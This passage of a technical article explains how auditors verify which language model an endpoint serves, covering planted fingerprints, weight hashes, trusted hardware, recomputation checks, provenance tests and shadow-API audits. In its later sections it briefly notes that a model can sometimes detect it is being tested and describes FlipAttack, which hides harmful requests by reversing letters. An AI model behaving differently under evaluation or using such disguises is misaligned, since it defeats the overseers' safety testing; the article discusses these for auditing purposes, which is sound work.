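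Even a fixed name eventually stops working. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates for snapshots and whole model families, and after a model is shut down, nobody outside the company can repeat a test on it.

### When another model answers

Some services answer some requests with a different model. Several recent Claude models come with classifiers, separate programs that can block a request on safety grounds. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a classifier blocks a request, the developer receives a response marked as a refusal, with the policy area that triggered it. The developer can also name a fallback model in the request. Anthropic's server then retries the blocked request on that model and notes the switch in the result.

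In Anthropic's own chat application, the switch is automatic by default. When the classifiers block a request to Claude Fable 5 or 5.1, Anthropic currently passes biology and chemistry requests to Opus 5 and requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the response shows which model wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that after a switch from Opus 5, the conversation stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back.

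Without these labels, an examiner would attribute the fallback's answers to the model requested. Inspect, the evaluation software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lets an evaluator list up to three fallback models. Suppose a model answers 85 of 100 tasks and gets 68 right (80%), while its fallback answers the other 15 and gets 6 right (40%). The combined score of 74% doesn't describe either model, so the evaluator should report the two sets of answers separately.

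All of this information comes from the provider. A customer can read which model is supposed to have produced a response, but that label can be wrong just as easily as the endpoint's name.

### Chain and Hash: a mark that is hard to claim falsely

The usual way to mark a model is to fine-tune it, before release, to give chosen answers to secret questions. A suspect system that gives the same answers probably descends from the marked model.

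But a secret list of questions and answers also makes false claims easy. A rival that notices Tern-9B answers an odd question with "Sure" could present that question and answer as its own mark. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026), in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, prevent this by not letting the claimant choose the answers.

The owner first writes a list $Q$ of, for example, ten questions. They can be strings of ten random tokens, or sensible questions that users would rarely ask. The owner also prepares a list $R$ of 256 short answers, such as "Absolutely" and "Without a doubt". For each question $q_i$, the owner computes a hash of the question together with both complete lists:

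$$H_i = \mathrm{Hash}(q_i \,\|\, Q \,\|\, R)$$

The symbol $\|$ joins the texts end to end. The last byte of $H_i$ is a number from 0 to 255, which selects the answer from $R$. Nobody can predict a hash without computing it, so the answers are effectively random, but anyone who has the lists can check them.

The required answer to the odd question on the rival's list would be "Sure" only about once in 256 times. If the rival reworded another question to fix this, the required answers to all ten would change. A rival who has the weights could still train a new mark into a copy. Russinovich and colleagues settle such disputes by date, because the real owner's mark is already in the earliest public version.

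The test accepts a claim if the suspect model gives at least two of the ten required answers. If an unmarked model gives each answer with a probability of 0.1%, an assumed rate higher than the measured one, the probability of a false match is about 1 in 22,000. A marked model that remembers each answer 90% of the time almost always passes.

That calculation assumes one list fixed in advance. A claimant who could try many lists and present the best one would have many more chances of a false match, so the owner should publish a hash of the list when releasing the model. Requiring six matches would also lower the probability of a false match to about $2 \times 10^{-16}$, while still detecting 99.8% of copies that reproduce each answer 90% of the time. But if fine-tuning reduced that rate to 30%, requiring two matches would detect 85% of copies and requiring six would detect only 5%.

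### Making the mark last

A system prompt can hide a mark. If the rail company tells Milo to talk like a pirate, it may answer a secret question in pirate language. Russinovich and colleagues therefore include many system prompts in the training data, each with the required answer unchanged. They also put a few random tokens before and after the questions, so that the model learns to respond to the question whatever surrounds it. To protect the model's ordinary behaviour, they add other questions and penalise changes in its answers to them:

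$$L = L_{\text{mark}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the model's error on the required answers. The second measures how far its token probabilities on ordinary questions have moved from the original model's, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Training stops when the model gives each required answer with at least 90% probability.

The researchers measured how well the mark persisted under seven system prompts. When models were trained without the varied prompts, both the pirate prompt and an instruction to discuss only the weather hid the mark in all three models tested. When the varied prompts were included in training, models gave the required answers to random-token questions more than 99% of the time, and to natural questions 82.8% of the time on average.

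They then fine-tuned two marked versions of Llama 3 8B on general instructions (Alpaca), medical conversations (ChatDoc) or both. The table shows how many rounds of questions an owner would need for a 99% chance of getting two required answers, under the least favourable system prompt.

| Marked model and later training | Random-token questions | Natural questions |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then Alpaca | 2 | 270 |
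| Pretrained, then Alpaca and ChatDoc | 6 | 35 |
| Instruction-tuned, then ChatDoc | 25 | 2 |

Neither kind of question was always better. The results for the pretrained model are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers let the owner adjust the prompt format. Rounding the weights to 8 bits had almost no effect, lowering the probability of the required answers by less than 2.5%.

Planting the mark did little harm to the models' quality. Across four models, no benchmark score fell by more than 1.5% of its original value except in grade-school mathematics, where using natural questions lowered the pretrained Llama 3 8B's score by 6.2%. The same model became much better at following instructions, probably because the training included so many instructions. Training took between eight minutes and ten hours on eight A100 graphics processors.

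### Planting thousands of marks

Proving ownership with Chain and Hash means revealing all the questions, because every hash depends on the full list. Anyone who sees the proof can recognise the questions next time. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, therefore look for ways to plant many fingerprints in one model. An owner with thousands can reveal a few in each dispute, or give every licensed copy its own set.

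Large numbers of marks can damage a model if the answers are unnatural. Training it to answer an ordinary question with a random word requires a large change in its probabilities. Nasery and colleagues choose an answer that is sensible but uncommon, using a method they call Perinucleus sampling:

1. List the possible next tokens from most to least probable.
2. Set aside the top tokens that together account for 80% of the probability.
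3. Pick one of the next three at random.

If the token probabilities are 70%, 15%, 5%, 3%, 2% and so on, the method skips the first two tokens and picks from the next three. In the paper's example, the model learns to give the official language of Germany as "Deutsch" instead of "German".

After every training step, the researchers move the weights three quarters of the way back to the original model's, and they take a quarter of the training examples from that model's own output. They planted 24,576 marks in Llama 3.1 8B this way and report little loss on a standard set of benchmarks, whereas earlier methods damaged the model after a few hundred. More of the marks also survived fine-tuning on Alpaca than with the earlier methods.

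Using more marks makes a false match less likely. If an unrelated model gives each answer with a probability of at most $1/k$, the probability that it gives more than $m$ of $M$ answers is at most:

$$\exp\left(-\frac{2}{M}\left(m-\frac{M}{k}\right)^2\right)$$

With $k = 3$, this limit is 24% for six matches out of ten, but less than one in a million for 60 out of 100. The limit is very conservative, since the chosen answers had an average probability of only 1.4% even in the original model.

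These marks are less reliable under unusual system prompts. When Russinovich and colleagues applied the method to Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model gave every required answer under an ordinary prompt but fewer than 10% under prompts such as the pirate one. Using the method's option to train with the model's chat template raised this to about 90%, but the model then no longer followed system prompts reliably. The researchers who ran this test had invented a different method, but a company like the rail operator would notice this problem immediately, and benchmark scores alone would not have revealed it. The two approaches can also be combined by using a hash to choose among the answers for a large number of marks.

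Planted marks, like fingerprints, can fail against a determined adversary. They also don't help in checking an instance, because they have to survive changes in configuration and so can't be used to detect them.

### Hashes and trusted hardware

Comparing a copy of the weights with a published hash takes very little computation, since a provider only has to hash the file when loading it. But the hash covers only the weights, and a customer who cannot see the server has to trust that the provider loaded the file it hashed.

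A trusted execution environment (TEE) can replace this trust in the provider. It is an isolated area of a processor whose contents the server's operator can neither read nor alter. In a process called remote attestation, the hardware hashes the software loaded into the TEE and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. That software can also hash the model's weights. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. The customer must then trust the hardware's maker instead, as Cai and colleagues point out, and somebody must inspect the software to confirm that it does what it should.

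They measured the cost for Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor.

| Measurement | Requests at once | Without TEE | With TEE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.2% |
| Wait for first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.2% |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.4% |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.9% |

The last row matters most to a busy provider, which charges by the token. The overhead could differ for large models that run on many processors.

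Attestation covers whatever the provider hashes, which can be the weights alone or also the system prompt and the scaffold, but not an outside service such as a web search. It could also help customers of closed models, who never see the weights, because an unchanged attested hash would show that the weights are the same ones they tested earlier. Customers can't add attestation themselves, so the provider would have to offer it.

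### Recomputing part of the work

A customer who has the weights can also repeat the provider's computation, but an exact comparison fails because machines round differently. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to commercial endpoints at temperature zero, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models.

Checking an answer can be much faster than generating it, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one at a time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual speedup at three to five times.

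*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares activations. At every 32nd token, the provider takes the 128 largest activations from the last layer, since rounding affects large values least. To save space, it stores them as a polynomial. For example, if unit 3 has the value 7 and unit 5 has the value 11, the line $y = 2x + 1$ passes through (3, 7) and (5, 11), so 2 and 1 are enough to record both. The real method uses 128 coefficients and takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space needed to store all the activations for those tokens.

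The verifier feeds the same prompt and answer through a trusted copy and compares the values. A computer stores each value as a power of two, called the exponent, and a more precise remainder. The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the remainders differ too much. Across different graphics processors and software, an honest provider had at most 28 differing exponents. A wrong model produced at least 125, and an added system prompt at least 67, even when the prompt was a short instruction to praise tacos. The method made no errors in these tests, though Ong and colleagues expect very small changes to a prompt or to the weights to be harder to detect.

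Recording the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking them took 81 milliseconds. A zero-knowledge proof would not require giving the verifier the weights, but a 2,000-token answer would need about 41 days of computation, based on the figures that Ong and colleagues cite for one such system.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with computers contributed by outsiders, describes using TOPLOC to check a random selection of the contributors' work. The project paid for valid results and penalized invalid ones. Contributors didn't know which results it would check, so they had a reason to do all of the work honestly.

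TOPLOC proves that an answer and its activations fit the claimed model, but it can't show that the model chose the words. Karvonen and colleagues check this too with a method called Token-DiFR. Many servers choose a token by adding random noise $g_i$ to every token's score $z_i$ and taking the highest total:

$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(z_i + T g_i)$$

The noise comes from a random number generator, which produces the same noise whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the provider and the verifier share the seed, they should nearly always choose the same token. If their tokens differ, the verifier measures how far the provider's token falls short of the verifier's.

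Suppose the verifier's scores for two words are 5.0 and 4.6, the noise is 0.2 and 0.9, and the temperature is 1. The totals are 5.2 and 5.5, so the server should choose the second word. A server with rounded weights might have scores of 5.3 and 4.4, which give totals of 5.5 and 5.3, and would choose the first word. The verifier records the gap of 0.3 between its own two totals. Small rounding differences rarely cause gaps this large, and averaging the gaps over many tokens reveals the substitution.

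In tests on three models, more than 98% of tokens matched when the provider was honest. The method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect rounding in the cache where a server stores intermediate results. The provider does no extra computation, and the verifier needs one pass through each answer it checks. A related method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit weights. Like TOPLOC, it doesn't check how the provider chose the words.

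The verifier must also decide how much difference to tolerate. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching between legitimate programs for running the model produced differences about as large as rounding the cache did. Karvonen and colleagues leave it to the user whether to accept such differences. When they accepted results from several types of hardware, their standard measure could no longer distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 for this model, although it could when provider and verifier used the same set-up.

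Someone who checks an endpoint themselves needs to trust only their own copy of the model and software. A customer can do this today for models with public weights at temperature zero, where no seed is needed, but a pass is weak evidence of how the provider handles requests at other temperatures. For closed models, only the developer or someone it has given the weights can run the check.

### Which changes each check would notice

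Suppose Tern-9B's developer planted a mark in it and published a hash of the weights. The methods should then give different results for the five companies that deployed it. Here, a "match" means that a deployment matches the developer's original one.

| Check | Unchanged | Quantized to 4 bits | Fine-tuned on contracts | New system prompt | Placed in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted mark | Match | Match | Probably a match | Match | Match |
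| Hash of the weights | Match | No match | No match | Match | Match |
| Attestation that includes prompt and scaffold | Match | No match | No match | No match | No match |
| Recomputation with the developer's settings | Match | No match | No match | No match | Match |

The research agent passes the recomputation because its instructions are in the user message, which the verifier repeats exactly. The check covers each call to the model, but not the tools or the program that decides what to send next. Milo fails because the verifier uses the developer's settings, which have no system prompt. If the rail company disclosed its prompt, the verifier could include it, and a match would support the company's claims about both the prompt and the weights.

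## What does an identification prove in an audit, an accusation or a comparison?

Suppose Tern-9B's developer runs a lineage test on "Clause", the contract model, and gets a match. The chance that the match is right depends on the test's error rates and on how likely the connection was before the test.

### How often a match is right

Zhang and colleagues report that Stemma, their test of shared unusual errors, finds 87.8% of related pairs at a 1% false positive rate. If an owner applies it to 10,000 models, 100 of which are derivatives, it will flag about 88 of the derivatives and 99 of the 9,900 unrelated models. Fewer than half of the matches are then right. If $\pi$ is the share of suspects that are derivatives, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, the calculation is:

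$$P(\text{derivative}\mid\text{match}) = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{0.01\times 0.878}{0.01\times 0.878+0.99\times 0.01} = 0.47$$

A match is more conclusive when the owner already had good reason to suspect one particular model. If the chance of a connection was 50% before the test, a match raises it to 99%. If the model doesn't match, the chance is still 11%, because the test misses about one derivative in eight.

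Independent evidence also helps. In the first example, the odds were 1 to 99 before the test, and a match multiplies them by 87.8 (the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate), to about 0.89 to 1, or a probability of 47%. Suppose the suspect's vocabulary also contains an unusual token that appears in 90% of Tern's derivatives and 3% of unrelated models. This multiplies the odds by another 30 and raises the probability to 96%.

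The multiplication works only if unrelated models that passed the first test pass the second as rarely as other unrelated models do. Two tests of behaviour can easily give the same false match, for example when an unrelated model was trained on nearly the same text as the source. If half of the unrelated models that passed the first test also passed the second, while 90% of derivatives did, the second match would raise the probability only from 47% to 61%.

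These calculations also treat the false positive rate as known, when researchers have to estimate it from a limited number of trials. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a test that looks for a fingerprint in a model's responses and had no false positives in 100 calibration trials. Taking the rate to be zero would make every match certain. The researchers instead use the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the trials. At 95% confidence, it is the rate $p$ at which 100 trials would produce no false positives 5% of the time:

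$$(1-p)^{100} = 0.05, \qquad p \approx 2.95\%$$

They calculate the bound for three base models, take the highest, and accept a claim of ownership only if at least 22 of 100 responses contain the fingerprint. If Stemma's false positive rate were 2.95% instead of 1%, the 47% in the first example would fall to 23%.

### Provenance sets

An owner usually suspects a particular model, but a platform that receives an unknown model may have to compare it with dozens of possible sources. If it tests 50 unrelated candidates, each with a 1% false positive rate, it has a 39% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. The unknown model may also have more than one true source, such as a parent and a grandparent.

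Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, propose a test that returns a set of candidates. It sends the same prompts to every candidate and to the suspect and measures how far apart their responses are. If $\bar L_i$ is candidate $i$'s average distance from the suspect and $\bar L$ is the average over all candidates, the score is:

$$t_i = \frac{\bar L_i - \bar L}{\sqrt{\widehat{\mathrm{var}}(\bar L_i - \bar L)}}$$

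The candidate with the lowest score is the closest relative to its variability. To check whether it is unusually close, the test repeatedly shuffles each prompt's distances among the candidates and recomputes the lowest score. If no more than 5% of the shuffles give a score as low as the real one, the test moves the candidate into the provenance set and starts again with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate is unusually close.

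Suppose five candidates have average distances of 0.30, 0.45, 0.69, 0.70 and 0.71. The first is 0.27 below the average of all five, so it goes into the set. The second is 0.19 below the average of the remaining four, so it goes in too. The closest of the last three is only 0.01 below their average. With 1,000 prompts, a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the test stops with two models in the set.

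Qiu and colleagues prove that, as the number of prompts grows, the set has at least the chosen probability, here 95%, of containing every true ancestor among the candidates. They tested the method on 455 models with up to 3 billion parameters, using 100,000 prompts. When two of 50 candidates were true ancestors, the set contained both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average.

The 95% covers the risk of missing an ancestor, but not the risk of including an unrelated model. If the invented example used 100,000 prompts, even the gap of 0.01 would probably be statistically significant, and the set would include an unrelated candidate. The sets in the experiments stayed close to the right size, but the proof that the method finds exactly the right set assumes that every ancestor is closer to the suspect than any unrelated model. The two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same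 text violate this assumption.

The result also depends on the other candidates. A candidate can stand out only if most of the others are further away, so if an examiner enters only two equally close parents, the set will probably be empty. With a single candidate, the published procedure stops before running any test. An examiner therefore has to include plenty of models known to be unrelated.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that an accused developer could use the first p-value as a "non-infringement score". It averaged more than 0.85 when the candidates included no ancestor and was close to zero when they included one. That gap is useful, but a score of 0.85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of innocence. If the test's assumptions held exactly, innocent models would score about 0.5 on average. A high score can also come from using too few prompts to detect a real connection.

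### Attribution: who produced the results?

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) investigated resellers they call shadow APIs. (This Zhang did not work on Stemma.) Shadow APIs use their own credentials to sell indirect access to closed models, often to people in countries the official provider doesn't serve. Their customers have particular reason to ask which model they are using, because the resellers don't publish where they send requests.

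The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. They found 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. They then searched other code for those APIs' addresses and found 17 services used in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the services.

They then audited three services, comparing eight models on each with the official endpoints. LLMmap, the eight-question test, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to the wrong model. Another three matched the right model, but their answers were more than 1.25 times as far from the stored fingerprint as the official endpoint's. The 11 failures are of several kinds.

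| LLMmap's closest match | Endpoints | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another developer | 4 | Sold as GPT-4o-mini, matched Qwen2.5-7B |
| A larger or newer model from the same family | 4 | Sold as GPT-5-mini, matched GPT-5 |
| Another DeepSeek version or mode | 3 | Sold as DeepSeek-Reasoner, matched DeepSeek-Chat |

A reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to replace GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, and LLMmap is known to confuse closely related models. But a second test, Model Equality Testing, supports most of the failures. It compares two samples of responses. On answers to the AIME 2025 mathematics contest, it agreed with LLMmap on 22 of the 24 endpoints, rejecting nearly all those that LLMmap had matched to a model other than the one claimed and accepting nearly all the others. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the two tests agreed on 17. The endpoints that failed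 both tests probably differed from the official ones, even if LLMmap named the wrong replacement.

LLMmap almost certainly named the wrong model when it matched what two services offered as GPT-5 to GLM-4-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. Accuracy on AIME fell by only 2 and 8 percentage points on these services, while Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, solved just 3.3% of the same problems. LLMmap picks the closest model on its list, so the services may have used a model that wasn't on it, or GPT-5 with extra instructions. The large distances, 20.9 and 23.5 compared with 13.1 for the official endpoint, fit either explanation.

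Zhang and colleagues also tested LLMmap on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three of them honest. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of 24 honest endpoints would fail by chance, on average. But three honest endpoints can't represent all the legitimate ways to serve a model, so the real rate may be higher.

### Difference, substitution and intent

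Zhang and colleagues distinguish three claims that need different evidence:

- **Divergent behaviour:** the endpoint's accuracy, speed or wording differs from the official one's. This doesn't show why.
- **Evidence of substitution:** a fingerprint matches a specific other model. Because the test can be wrong, a match supports this explanation without proving it.
- **A deceptive model claim:** the reseller sells the endpoint under one name while its fingerprint matches another model. The researchers use the term for this mismatch and don't claim to know what the operator intended.

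A reseller may not know that its supplier switched the model, so calling the reseller "deceptive" could mislead the many readers who take the word to mean deliberate. An investigator could not distinguish this case from fraud by the reseller using the responses alone, and would need evidence such as routing records or internal messages to prove intent.

The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show why it is useful to distinguish divergence from substitution. LLMmap matched it to the right model on all three services, but accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 83.82% on the official endpoint to an average of 36.95% on the three services. Accuracy on a set of legal questions fell by 40 to 43 percentage points.

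Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services ran the real model but turned off or shortened its reasoning to save money. Running the official endpoint without reasoning would test this. The three services agreed with the official answers almost equally often on MedQA, between 49.57% and 49.65% of the time, which suggests a common cause, possibly a shared supplier or the same fault in how they handle requests. Eleven of the 17 services identified in the study used the same family of open-source software, but the researchers couldn't establish what caused the fall in accuracy.

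A scientist who used one of these services and reported 37% as Gemini 2.5 Flash's medical accuracy would have misled readers, even though the fingerprint correctly identified the model. The audit can't show how many of the 187 papers contain such errors, because it tested only three of the services, between September and December 2025, after many of the papers had appeared.

### Accusations of copying

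A public accusation of copying can cost a developer its funding. Upstage was one of five teams competing in a South Korean government project to build AI models from scratch. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Seok-hyun Ko, the head of Sionic AI, claimed on 1 January 2026 that Upstage had derived Solar Open 100B from a Chinese model, Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. His evidence was a 96.8% similarity in parts of the models' LayerNorm parameters, the numbers each layer uses to rescale its activations.

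At a verification meeting Upstage held the next day, its chief executive, Sunghoon Kim, said that the company had trained the model from scratch and that the similarity was a statistical illusion, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations*.

The cosine similarity between two models' LayerNorm parameters can be misleadingly high because these parameters are mostly positive, even after training. Suppose one model has the values (1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8) and another has (1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8). Their cosine similarity is 4/4.16, or about 0.96, mainly because all the values are close to 1. Subtracting each model's average of 1 leaves (0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2), which have a cosine similarity of zero.

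Sionic AI later accepted this point. Its *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* explains that the shared average can inflate the similarity, so a value of 0.99 means little until other pairs of models have been compared. The same value would be strong evidence if it were measured across all of a model's weights, because these are spread around zero and have almost no similarity between independently trained models.

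Shared software is also weak evidence of shared weights. Digital Today reports that Upstage reused parts of an open-source codebase to make its model easier to run, and that it corrected the licence notice. Yoo (2026) reports in *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions* that the dispute ended within a week with a public apology and a technical verification.

The evidence against another team, led by Naver Cloud, was much stronger. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* reports that the vision encoder in its HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, the part that processes images and video, had a cosine similarity of more than 99.5% to one from Alibaba's Qwen. The Pearson correlation, which subtracts the averages first, was more than 98.9%, so the explanation for Solar doesn't apply here. The two encoders very probably share an origin. The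 match doesn't show where the language part of the model came from. Whether a borrowed encoder broke the rules depended on what the project meant by "from scratch".

### When the base model is known

The company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without saying what it was based on. VentureBeat reports that a developer soon routed the tool's traffic through his own computer and found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

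An identifier could be wrong, but Cursor's staff confirmed the model's origin within hours. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) also names Kimi K2.5 as the base and describes further pretraining on code followed by large-scale reinforcement learning. The base might have been harder to identify with a fingerprint test, because long continued training weakened the older weight tests more than any other change did.

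The identification was correct, but Cursor had not stolen the model. Willison (2026) quotes a statement in which Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through an authorised commercial partnership. A Cursor co-founder admitted that the company should have disclosed the base model at launch. VentureBeat adds that Cursor may not initially have met the licence's attribution requirements. The remaining dispute was about credit, and comparing the models could not settle it.

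Outsiders can also confidently name the wrong developer. In the same month, an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, and many people thought it was DeepSeek's unreleased V4. Telegraph India's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* reported that the model had a trillion parameters, could process a million tokens at once and gave the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot. A week later, the phone maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro.

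All these clues were compatible with DeepSeek, but they would have been good evidence only if they were much less likely for other developers' models. Models from different developers can easily have the same specification or cutoff date, and people who didn't consider Xiaomi couldn't have reached the right answer.

Accusations of distillation are even harder to test. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, US officials and Anthropic accused the company of training on the outputs of American models, which Moonshot denied (Liu, 2026, *What is China’s Kimi K3 and why is the US so rattled*). Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). A lineage test that found no inherited weights would not clear Moonshot, because distillation doesn't require inheriting weights. Records of who sent large numbers of suitable queries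 to the American companies would be more relevant, but someone would still have to connect those queries to K3's training.

### When a safety result carries over

In an audit, an identification is useful only if it shows that earlier test results still apply. Richardeau and colleagues propose that a regulator store the fingerprint and evaluation results of each instance it examines, then reuse those results when an endpoint matches a stored fingerprint. If nothing matches, the regulator evaluates the new instance and adds it to the collection.

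The researchers' own method, FLIPS, isn't reliable enough yet to match instances to their safety records. It fails to recognise most unseen instances as new, so they would get the safety record of some other instance. The researchers also assume that the provider doesn't try to recognise the probes and answer them differently.

Even a much better test might not detect an important change in rare behaviour. Let $P$ and $Q$ be the distributions of responses from two instances to a set of prompts. For any group of responses $A$, such as the harmful ones, the two probabilities can differ by at most the total variation distance between the instances:

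$$|P(A)-Q(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

Suppose an audit finds harmful responses to 0.1% of requests, and a later comparison can rule out only distances above 0.02. The deployed instance could still give harmful responses to up to 2.1% of the same requests, 21 times the audited rate. To rule this out, the regulator would need a comparison aimed at harmful requests, which would nearly repeat the safety test.

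Findings about a model differ in how well they carry over to other deployments. If a model has explained how to carry out a dangerous task, any deployment of the same weights can probably produce the same explanation, if users have the same prompt, settings and tools. Failure at the task is weaker evidence, since a better scaffold or a little fine-tuning might let the model succeed. Refusal rates depend even more on the configuration and should count only for the configurations tested.

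Zhang and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through the official endpoint and three shadow APIs, using FlipAttack, which disguises harmful requests by reversing their letters. On one benchmark, the average harmfulness score was 0.90 for the official endpoint and around 0.67 for the shadow APIs, although LLMmap matched all of them to the right model. A researcher who tested through a shadow API would therefore have underestimated the risk from the official service. Even results from the right instance may not describe its behaviour in use, because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested.

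### What the law counts as a changed model

The European Commission's guidelines on modified models set the threshold for a provider's duties at a third of the original model's training computation. VentureBeat reports that Cursor's Lee Robinson said about a quarter of the total computation for Composer 2 came from its Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training. Cursor therefore used about three times as much computation as the original model, or about nine times the threshold. If the guidelines apply to Cursor, it would have a provider's duties for Composer 2, even though the model belongs to Kimi K2.5's lineage.

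Abliteration takes very little computation, so it would fall far below the threshold, as would a new system prompt. Under the guidelines, a model that no longer refuses anything can therefore count as the old model, while a heavily trained model that refuses exactly as before counts as new.

The computation threshold determines who is responsible for a model, not whether an old safety result is still valid. Richardeau and colleagues cite the EU AI Act and California's AI transparency law, SB 53, as reasons to develop tests for regulators, but their definition of an instance doesn't depend on computation. A regulator could use the threshold to assign duties and still require a short safety test after any change, however little computation the change took.

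### Fair comparisons

A benchmark score depends on the whole setup that produced it, not only the model. Cursor reports that Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual "in our harness", so the scores describe the model inside Cursor's scaffold. Cursor also trained Composer 2 in that scaffold. Another model might do worse there simply because it wasn't trained with those tools, and Composer 2 might do worse elsewhere.

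What has to stay the same depends on the claim that the comparison is meant to support.

| Claim | What both sides must share | What may differ |
|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint is better than another | Tasks, scoring, precision, system prompt, sampling settings, scaffold and limits | Only the weights |
| One instance is better than another | Tasks, scoring, scaffold and limits | Weights, precision, system prompt and sampling settings |
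| One product is better than another | Tasks and scoring | Everything else, including cost |

A single shared scaffold is not always enough for the first two claims, since it may suit one model better. Even within one scaffold, Composer 2's score of 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, doesn't alone show how much Cursor's training of Composer 2 achieved. Showing that also requires the unmodified Kimi K2.5's score in the same scaffold.

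Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers report the endpoint's full address, the claimed model version, the date of access and the price tier. They also want researchers to publish the raw responses, with the time and number of tokens for each, and the accuracy of at least three separate runs. For a reader to attribute a score to an instance, the report would also need to include:

- a hash of the weights, or a dated snapshot name if the model is closed;
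- the numerical precision, if the provider discloses it;
- the complete system prompt;
- the temperature, other sampling settings and level of reasoning;
- the version of the scaffold, its tools and its limits on steps, time and tokens;
- any answers that came from a fallback model.

If the model is closed, the hash and often the precision will be missing, so readers have to trust the provider's description of part of the instance. Reporting identification test results can make that description more credible. Zhang and colleagues recommend checking an endpoint with both LLMmap and Model Equality Testing before collecting data, repeating a few probes every day or every few thousand requests, and avoiding an endpoint that fails any check.

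This advice should allow for false alarms. If each daily check has a 3% false positive rate and the errors are independent, an endpoint that always serves the claimed model has about a 60% chance of failing at least once in 30 days. A researcher should therefore repeat a failed check before discarding the endpoint, or set a stricter threshold for the daily checks.

The researchers also recommend flagging an endpoint if the standard deviation of its accuracy across sessions is more than 5%. An endpoint serving the advertised model could exceed that limit through changes in hardware and batch size alone if the benchmark is as small as the 30-problem contest that Yuan and colleagues used. The rule would work better with several hundred problems.
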